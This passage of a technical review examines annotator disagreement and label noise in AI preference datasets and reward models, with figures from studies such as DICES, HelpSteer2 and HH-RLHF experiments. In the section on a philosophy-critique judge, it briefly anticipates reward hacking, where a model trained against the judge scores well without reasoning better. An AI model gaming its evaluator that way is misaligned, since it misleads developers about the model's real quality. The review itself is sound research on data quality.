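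| Missing knowledge | An annotator doesn't know that a comforting claim about bankruptcy law is false | Training, a specialist or a factual critique |
| Ambiguous item | The user doesn't say whether they want comfort or advice | Rewording, if the project wrote the item |
| Different values or tastes | Some people find frankness kind, and others find it cold | Nothing, and the project should keep the votes |

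Training and critique are reasonable remedies for carelessness, unclear rubrics and missing knowledge because annotators would usually accept the correction. For example, an annotator who learns that a reply contains a false claim will often want to change their vote. Training should not try to change someone's view that frankness is kind, because that view is not a mistake.

Ambiguity is harder to classify. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a taxonomy that treats ambiguity as a source of noise, along with sloppy annotation and missing information, and separates all three from real subjectivity. Treating ambiguity as noise makes more sense for exam questions, which their writers can reword, than for messages from real users, who will keep writing ambiguous ones. A split vote on such a message can indicate that the chatbot should ask what the user wants.

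### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that dataset creators should decide in advance whether they want annotators' opinions. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the single standard set by the guidelines, whatever their own views. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and the dataset records the range. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to train a model that enforces its content policy, while a researcher studying what different people consider hateful needs descriptive ones.

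To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group of 20 | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
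| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 73.9 per cent is about what a group of 20 would get if three people dissented on every post. In the control group, asking about criteria instead of feelings did not raise agreement, so the detailed guidelines probably caused the higher agreement in the prescriptive group. Members of that group were answering a different question, so their higher agreement doesn't mean that they came to share a view of hatefulness.

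Both approaches have drawbacks. A prescriptive project has to choose whose standard to write down, and its guidelines will never cover every case, but outsiders can read the standard and object to it. A descriptive project needs many annotators from the population it wants to describe, and it can't use agreement to measure quality, since low agreement may accurately reflect differences of opinion. Röttger and colleagues are most critical of projects that never choose between the two approaches. Such projects have guidelines too vague to impose a standard and too few annotators to survey opinion.

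### Why people disagree about AI answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used individual annotators' judgements to look for the causes of disagreement in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 preference datasets. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. About 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged.

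The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each. The table shows the most common causes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the full list add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
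| The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The "errors" in the table are faults in the AI answers, which some annotators may have missed or minded less than others. The list of causes has no category for inattentive annotators, so if one answer is long and the other short, a careless click can look like a disagreement about length. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

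Still, carelessness probably does not explain most of these disputes, because people differ about how long an answer should be. A chatbot trained only on the majority's choices may be too wordy for everyone else.

AI judges' verdicts tend to obscure these differences. On MultiPref, the judge in the study picked a winner in 73.1 per cent of pairs where the annotators agreed and 73.8 per cent of pairs where they diverged. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when the annotators diverged (57.3 per cent) than when they agreed (64.6 per cent).

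### Safety ratings from 104 people

People also disagree about what is safe. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the US of different ages, genders and ethnic groups. They all rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

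Agreement within ethnic groups varied, but the pattern depended on the measure. On a measure of inter-rater reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. On two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular label, white raters agreed significantly more and multiracial raters significantly less. These measures describe agreement within groups, not between them. Each group had only 13 to 25 people.

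Safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34 per cent of conversations. On 30 per cent, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and on 4 per cent it was the other way round. If the crowd had overlooked real dangers, training would have helped. But the experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a stricter standard. Training the crowd to match them would raise agreement in either case.

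Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from error. For example, their check for identical labels probably caught people who weren't reading, but it could also remove someone who honestly considered every conversation safe.

### Preferences from several countries

Some disagreements never reach a dataset because the replies annotators choose between are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the replies are secular, annotators cannot express the first preference.

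The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies written to reflect different values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. AI models' answers varied much less. When models generated four answers to a request in the usual way, an average across models of only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer that an AI judge classed as reflecting traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60 per cent.

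They used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how opinion divides on a single request. The project trained its annotators and tested their attention. Training need not remove disagreement, as long as it teaches people how to do the task and lets them choose their own answers.

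The annotators came through a data-labelling company, and only a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so the dataset is less representative than the survey. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that the dataset also covers few non-Western countries. *PLURAL* covers 20 countries by having AI models turn 2,000 people's answers to a values survey into about 500,000 comparisons. Those people never saw the replies that *PLURAL* lists as their preferences, so it predicts their choices and can't replace a record of them.

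A project can also collect a range of views and then lose it while tidying the data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset for which about 1,000 people from 19 countries rated criteria for good answers and could add their own. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the core version keeps up to four compatible ones per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the core version omits two conflicting criteria that appear in the full version, one for including relevant Islamic context and the other for avoiding religious commentary unless the user requests it.

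In a later test, the full version matched the crowd's average ranking of answers in 75 per cent of comparisons, and the core version in 76 per cent. A project that checked only the average ranking would conclude that it had lost nothing by dropping the conflicting criteria.

### Training a model to predict the split

A model can learn how divided people are over two answers instead of a single winner. An ordinary reward model can't express this well, because it may give two answers nearly equal scores when everyone finds them equally good or when people strongly disagree about which is better.

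Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict an average score and a spread for each answer. The model treats an annotator's scores for two answers as random draws. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference. Suppose two answers have the same average and independent scores. If each answer's standard deviation is 0.2, the model predicts that 92 per cent of annotators will call the pair a tie. If each standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 14 per cent will, while about 30 per cent will strongly prefer the first answer and about 30 per cent the second.

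The researchers tested how often such a model would rate a randomly chosen diverging pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Guessing would succeed half the time. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615, while an ordinary reward model trained on majority labels scored 0.458. The two predicted which answer people preferred equally well. The new model is better at detecting disputes, but it still misses many.

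Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to state the probability that a person would prefer answer B. One of their methods needs only a single vote per pair. If the judge predicts p, and y is 1 for a vote for B and 0 for a vote for A, the reward is

1 − (p − y)²

If a share q of people prefer B, the average reward is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

which is highest when p equals q. With a 60 per cent share, a judge that predicts 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, and one that predicts certain victory for B earns 0.60. The judge therefore does best by reporting the true split, even though each vote is only for A or B.

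The votes in the large-scale experiment came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model that judged each pair while playing a randomly chosen persona. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can learn to predict another model's varied answers, which may differ from the range of views among real people.

Even by that standard, the predictions were rough. The best version of one judge, based on the model Gemma 2, had a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 28 percentage points. The test compared its predictions with how just ten votes on each pair were split, but random variation in those votes could account for at most a third of the squared error. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence was enough to reduce the error from 0.116 to 0.084.

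Li and colleagues also tested the judge on 1,000 items that three human experts had labelled. The judge matched the experts' majority 73.2 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for GPT-4. This test uses real people's labels, but it measures whether the judge can pick the majority's choice, so it gives little evidence of whether the judge can predict the size of the minority.

### The case for one standard

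Some tasks need consistent labels even when people disagree. If four of ten annotators get the pendulum question wrong, the split is information about the annotators, and a model wouldn't be more useful if it gave the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. Safety rules also have to work the same way for everyone. A developer that has decided its model should refuse a dangerous request can't have it comply for the three users in ten who consider the request harmless. In such projects, Röttger and colleagues regard disagreement as a problem to fix, because either annotators have misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate.

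Developers may also want one policy for disputed cases, such as refusing if anyone thinks an answer would be unsafe, but AI judges can unfairly penalise a model that follows it. *Diverging Preferences* examined 50 of the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a chatbot test that uses AI judges. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always favoured the answer that complied.

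Those who want one standard can also point out that disagreement is sometimes plain inconsistency. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people labelled images for visibility, with classes such as "clear" and "cloudy". When the project's reference annotator relabelled 232 images after three months, 46 per cent of the exact labels stayed the same. Different people matched each other at nearly the same rate, 47 per cent, on another set of images, so it would be a mistake to read those differences as a clash of perspectives.

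A project can choose one standard without ignoring the range of views. In 2025, OpenAI compared input from over 1,000 people with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. Some disagreements revealed wording that the company could clarify, and others became proposals for change. OpenAI adopted some of these proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Datasets also benefit from recording annotators' own views before applying a rule. The project can still apply the rule afterwards, but it can't recover those views from the labels if it trained annotators to follow the rule from the start.

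### How to tell which case applies

A project should first decide what the labels are for. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends working out how far a task depends on personal beliefs and experience before deciding how to handle disagreement. Many tasks require both judgement against a fixed standard and personal opinion. An annotator comparing medical answers can apply a strict standard to the facts and give a personal opinion of the tone, as long as the project collects the two labels separately.

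To find out why annotators disagree, a project can have them judge some items again once they have had time to forget their first answers. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators always prefer the sympathetic reply and 40 per cent always prefer the frank one. Two random annotators will agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but each will always agree with their own earlier choice. If instead every annotator is undecided and picks the sympathetic reply with a probability of 60 per cent, they will agree with one another and with their own earlier choices 52 per cent of the time. So when annotators agree with themselves much more than with one another, their differences are stable.

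Stable differences may not be differences of value, because people can misread a rubric the same way twice. The project can test this by making one change at a time, such as clarifying the rubric for a random half of the annotators, adding a sentence saying that the user wants comfort, or pointing out a factual error. If the split disappears after one of these changes, the project has probably found the cause. Clarifications that tell people which answer to prefer will produce agreement whatever the cause was.

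Patterns over time can also help distinguish ambiguous texts from problems in the labelling process. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a project that labelled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout, which the paper attributes to indirect criticism that reads partly as a statement of fact. In later batches, confusion rose between all the labels, and the paper explains this by annotators labelling mechanically and working at different times. The general decline suggests a problem with the process. The constant confusion between two labels is less conclusive evidence of ambiguous texts, since a vague definition of "neutral" could also have caused it.

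Once a project has ruled out the other causes of a disagreement, it still needs enough annotators to measure the split. When six out of ten people prefer one answer, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of the wider population who prefer it runs from about 31 to 83 per cent. With 104 people, as in DICES, the interval for the same split would be about 50 to 69 per cent. Few projects can collect that many votes on every item, but they could do so for a random sample and for the requests where a wrong guess about people's values would matter most.

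## How reliable preference labels are, and what that does to trained models

Most preference datasets have one to five votes per pair of answers, far too few to measure how opinion divides. Their makers usually report how closely the annotators agreed, and the published kappas range from 0.27 to 0.89. Much of that range comes from differences in what the makers removed before calculating agreement.

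### Agreement in recent datasets

NVIDIA has released several large public datasets of this kind. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the same answers, ranging from "slightly better" to "much better", with no option for a tie. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale for over 40,000 new pairs, with specialists hired for science, code and languages other than English.

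The table compares these datasets with MultiPref and a small check in *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025). All kappas are quadratic weighted.

| Data | Annotators per item | Agreement | Ties | Contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | 3 to 5, closest three kept | kappa 0.791 | Equal scores allowed | Dropped |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, raw | 3 to 5 | kappa 0.489 | No tie option | Kept |
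| HelpSteer2-Preference, final | 3 to 5, closest three kept | kappa 0.878 | Near-ties dropped | Dropped |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5, closest three kept | kappa 0.890 | No tie option, near-ties kept | Dropped |
| MultiPref | 4 | kappa 0.268 | Allowed | Kept |
| TaP check | 3 | 76.7 to 80.0% | Allowed | Kept |

The TaP figures are raw percentages of agreement between three PhD students who each judged 300 pairs. They are slightly higher than the 73 to 77 per cent typical of OpenAI's projects from 2020 to 2022. The dataset's own labels came from GPT-4, so the figures don't describe them. The average of 78.5 per cent would be an ordinary kappa of about 0.57 if the students had never chosen a tie and had picked each answer equally often, or about 0.68 if they had used all three options equally. The pairs may also have been fairly easy to judge, because the answers came from 65 models of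 very different sizes.

Filtering explains most of the rise in annotator agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, then dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where those three still differed by more than two points. This raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843 without any annotator changing a judgement. Also dropping near-ties (pairs whose average judgement rounded to zero) raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 includes near-ties, so it is best compared with 0.843.

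Keeping only the most similar labels can make annotators appear to agree when they don't. Suppose five people each choose between A and B by tossing a coin. At least three will always match, so a project that keeps the three most similar labels will report perfect agreement on every pair.

Agreement on the original HelpSteer2 scores improved partly because the researchers clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, and partly because they discarded outlying scores and the work of unreliable annotators. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, but the researchers and their supplier excluded about half of all annotations. When Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded annotations for their study of disagreement, kappa was 0.389.

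Agreement calculated before filtering estimates how closely another annotator would match the existing ones, while agreement calculated after filtering describes only the labels that were kept. The filtered labels may still be better for training, but their kappa doesn't measure that.

### How a wrong label changes the learned scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer A that scores d points more than B wins with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). If random errors flip a share ε of the labels, A wins with probability

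p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and the reward model that best fits the flipped labels learns the difference

d′ = ln(p′ / (1 − p′))

| Labels flipped | True difference 0.5 | True difference 2 | True difference 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With unlimited data, A still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Large score differences shrink the most, because a much worse answer is now sometimes labelled the winner. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, no learned difference can exceed ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2.

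With limited data, flipped labels also make the order of the answers less certain. For answers of similar quality, if a fraction ε of labels is flipped, each label carries about (1 − 2ε)² as much information as it would with no flips. At a flip rate of 20 per cent that is 0.36, so a project needs about 2.8 times as many labels to be equally certain of the order.

Developers can correct for random flips if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that does this. If L(A) is the usual penalty when the label favours A and L(B) the penalty when it favours B, the corrected penalty for a label favouring A is

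((1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)) / (1 − 2ε)

The flips cancel out when averaged over many labels, but ε is hard to find. The guide suggests that 5 to 20 per cent covers most real data, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39 per cent for Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF dataset. Without an answer key, nobody can easily tell how much of that 39 per cent is error and how much is difference of opinion.

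### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Researchers can avoid this problem by adding errors themselves. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the HH-RLHF pairs and trained two small reward models on the results. Swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered the accuracy of the smaller model, DeBERTa, by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy stayed above 61 per cent when 30 per cent were swapped. But swapping about 16 per cent of the labels halved the average difference between DeBERTa's scores for chosen and rejected answers. For the larger model, Gemma, the difference halved at about 33 per cent.

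The formula predicts a smaller difference, which does no harm by itself if the answers stay in the right order. Wu therefore also tested the reward models on a practical task. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the model trained on the unswapped labels scored the picks. The benefit of choosing shrank as more labels were swapped and disappeared at 50 per cent. Every reward model still gave its pick a higher score when it had more answers to choose from. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two.

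The unswapped labels were noisy too. In a separate part of the study, people agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of the original labels were wrong, swapping a random 10 per cent would raise the error rate only to 26 per cent. Errors in the test labels would hide part of the resulting loss in accuracy.

Reward models also tolerate random errors fairly well in other experiments. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found this in four datasets, and the models' confidence fell towards 50 per cent as errors increased. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on the RewardBench test when 25 per cent of its training labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532 when all were. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so making half the labels random is roughly like flipping a quarter of them.

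Labelling errors that follow a pattern are much more harmful than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label flips with flips that depended on answer length. The table shows how accurately a DPO-trained model distinguished chosen from rejected answers.

| Labels flipped | Random | Dependent on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
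| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10 per cent of labels according to length did more damage than flipping 40 per cent at random. The figures don't fall steadily, so small differences between rows probably mean little, but the gap between the columns is large. This result agrees with Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, in which a network learned consistent errors but not random ones.

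The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score differences, the reward models learned almost nothing useful, but swapping the 30 per cent with the largest differences did them little harm. Real annotators are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so experiments with purely random flips may underestimate the harm from real errors.

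Flipped preference labels can also make the final model worse. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that models trained with DPO and a related method gave rapidly worse answers as flips became more common. The chance of a flip varied from pair to pair.

Asking annotators to explain their choices doesn't reliably expose wrong labels. Wu had 50 people choose between answers, and on some trials showed them the rejected answer as if they had picked it. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and many gave reasons for preferring the answer they had turned down. The swaps would have been easier to spot if the page had still shown the two answers side by side, so a project that uses explanations as a check should keep both on the screen.

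### Does it help to train only on agreed pairs?

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing disputed pairs would reduce any harm from wrong labels, while developing AI characters for Meta's social apps. Three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, every pair with all three labels, and every pair with one of its labels picked at random.

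One kind of model scored replies separately, and the other compared them directly. Each model was tested on unanimous pairs and on a mixed set with one random label per pair.

| Training data | Separate scores, mixed test | Separate scores, unanimous test | Direct comparison, mixed test | Direct comparison, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
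| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Training on unanimous pairs had no clear advantage. All three versions improved accuracy on the unanimous test by about 4 to 6 points, and they differed by less than a point. One random label per pair worked about as well as three and cost a third as much to collect.

The gain was much smaller on the mixed test, partly because that test also includes pairs on which annotators split. If half its pairs were unanimous and the model improved by five points on those alone, its overall accuracy would rise by only 2.5 points. On the split pairs, even a model that always agreed with the majority would match a randomly chosen label only two-thirds of the time.

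Testing only on examples with unanimous labels makes improvement easier to see, but it excludes the examples on which annotators disagreed. Nie and colleagues also warn that engagement is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement among the training labels.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained reward models on either the majority label or every annotator's label. On MultiPref, accuracy was 66.3 per cent with majority labels and 64.8 per cent with all labels. On HelpSteer2, it was 68.3 and 67.8 per cent. The main change was in the models' confidence. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it ranked higher an average 79 per cent chance of being preferred, compared with 67 per cent for the model trained on all labels.

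Some researchers have flipped suspect labels instead of removing them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that flipping the 20 per cent of labels with the weakest measured preference improved a reward model. In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers flipped the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, about a quarter of those in HH-RLHF, and the resulting DPO model gave better answers.

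These results seem to conflict with Wu's, in which swapping labels on close pairs was very destructive. They probably differ because a model's disagreement with a label is a sign of error, while a small score difference may only mean that the choice was close. But a model trained mostly on majority choices will also disagree with annotators who hold a minority view, so flipping labels automatically would erase some of the disagreements that a project should keep.

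### A judge trained on a few hundred expert ratings

Expert ratings of arguments are too expensive to collect by the hundred thousand, so it matters whether a model can learn from a small number of them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model, to predict the LMCA ratings of philosophical critiques. The model answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning, and its rating is the average of the ten digits weighted by the probability it gives to each.

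The training method allows for some uncertainty in the expert's rating. If the rating corresponds to a 4, the model should put most of its probability on 4 and a little on nearby digits such as 3 and 5. This also stops the model from reaching the right average by splitting its probability between two extremes when the critique deserves a middling score.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained model beat the original on all five. They measured this with the same ranking error that Cooper and colleagues had calculated for the human raters. On one of the five splits, they also trained for longer.

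| Training on that split | Critiques used | Error, English | Error, Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three passes through the data | 343 | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve passes | 262 | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Twelve passes cut the error in English by about half, even though the researchers had set aside some of the training critiques for validation. The size of the improvement is uncertain because they tried the longer training on only one split.

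Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 AI-written critiques at 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model scored 29 per cent of them at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10 per cent of 42 human-written critiques with equally low ratings. After training, it scored none in either group that high. The original model may have given high scores to fluent, confident writing even when the reasoning was poor. The way AI judges had filtered the AI-written critiques may also explain part of the difference between the two groups.

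The researchers had the test critiques reworded to check whether the trained model was relying on style. The trained model kept its advantage over the original model and its ratings barely changed, so memorised phrases can't explain the improvement. After only three passes of training, it did worse than the original model on Mandarin translations in two of the five splits, but longer training largely removed the gap between the languages on the one split where the researchers tried it.

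However, rewording a critique keeps its structure. A judge that had learned to mark down a common type of objection, without checking whether it succeeded in that case, would also score both versions the same. A harder test would change one step so that a good argument fails, while keeping nearly all the wording. A judge that follows the reasoning should then lower its score sharply.

The researchers have not yet used the judge to train another model to reason better. They expect that model to find ways to score well without improving its arguments, and a few hundred ratings may leave many of these weaknesses in the judge uncorrected.

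### How to spend a fixed budget

A project with a fixed budget can label more items, collect more labels for each item, or pay for better-trained annotators. The (1 − 2ε)² rule gives a rough comparison. Suppose the budget is $3,000 and ordinary annotators label 75 per cent of close pairs correctly, at $1 a label. Training raises their accuracy to 85 per cent and the cost to $1.50 a label.

| Choice | Pairs labelled | Accuracy of the final label | Equivalent number of error-free labels |
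|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary label per pair | 3,000 | 75% | 750 |
| Majority vote of three | 1,000 | 84% | 473 |
| One label from a trained annotator | 2,000 | 85% | 980 |

In this example, training is the best investment as long as it less than doubles the cost of a label. Voting comes last because second and third labels on one pair add less than first labels on two new pairs. The order changes when pairs are expensive to write. If each new pair cost $5, the budget would cover 500 pairs with one ordinary label each, worth about 125 error-free labels, or 375 pairs with three ordinary labels each, worth about 177.

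The calculation assumes that mistakes are random, so it may understate the value of annotator training. If untrained annotators all favour long answers, collecting more labels from them will repeat the bias, and the experiment with length-dependent flips suggests how much damage that could do. Training that corrected the bias might help a reward model far more than the rise in accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent implies, but training that taught annotators a new shared bias would harm the model.

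Direct evidence covers only parts of this choice. The Meta experiment supports one label per pair for subjective training data, but it compared different labels for the same pool of pairs, so it didn't test whether the money saved would be better spent on new pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that reward models kept improving in the expected pattern as comparisons were added, even when 33.6 per cent of 300,000 simulated labels were wrong, though the pattern may need more data to emerge clearly.

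HelpSteer2 offers only limited evidence that quality matters more than quantity. A Llama 3 model trained on its roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 73.9 per cent for the same model trained on HH-RLHF, which is at least ten times larger. This gap doesn't measure the value of extra annotators, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the kind of label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also criticises RewardBench because features such as the formatting of mathematical answers can reveal the right choice.

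Projects can save annotators' time by collecting extra scores only for answers that annotators disagree on. For HelpSteer2, three annotators scored each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, so each answer took an average of 3.41 annotators instead of five. Projects can also get more from each judgement by asking how much better the preferred answer is. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, giving strong preferences more weight in training raised a reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7 per cent without any new pairs.

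Test data needs a different allocation, because one label per pair isn't enough to tell a model's errors from the annotator's. At least a sample should have several independent labels. Part of the budget should also be kept for later in the project, since even very reliable labels may be of limited use once the chatbot and its users have changed. One of Meta's reward models was right on 72.5 per cent of test pairs from the latest batch it was trained on, but only 57.2 per cent from the next batch. Its successor, which was also trained on data from the new batch, was right on 72.1 per cent of that batch's test pairs.

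To compare the three choices directly, researchers could give each the same budget, including the cost of recruiting and training annotators and writing new items. They would draw all the items from the same source, train the same model on each dataset, and have separate annotators compare the trained models' answers without knowing which dataset was used for each. Adding peer critique as a fourth choice would show whether it improves the trained model as well as the labels.
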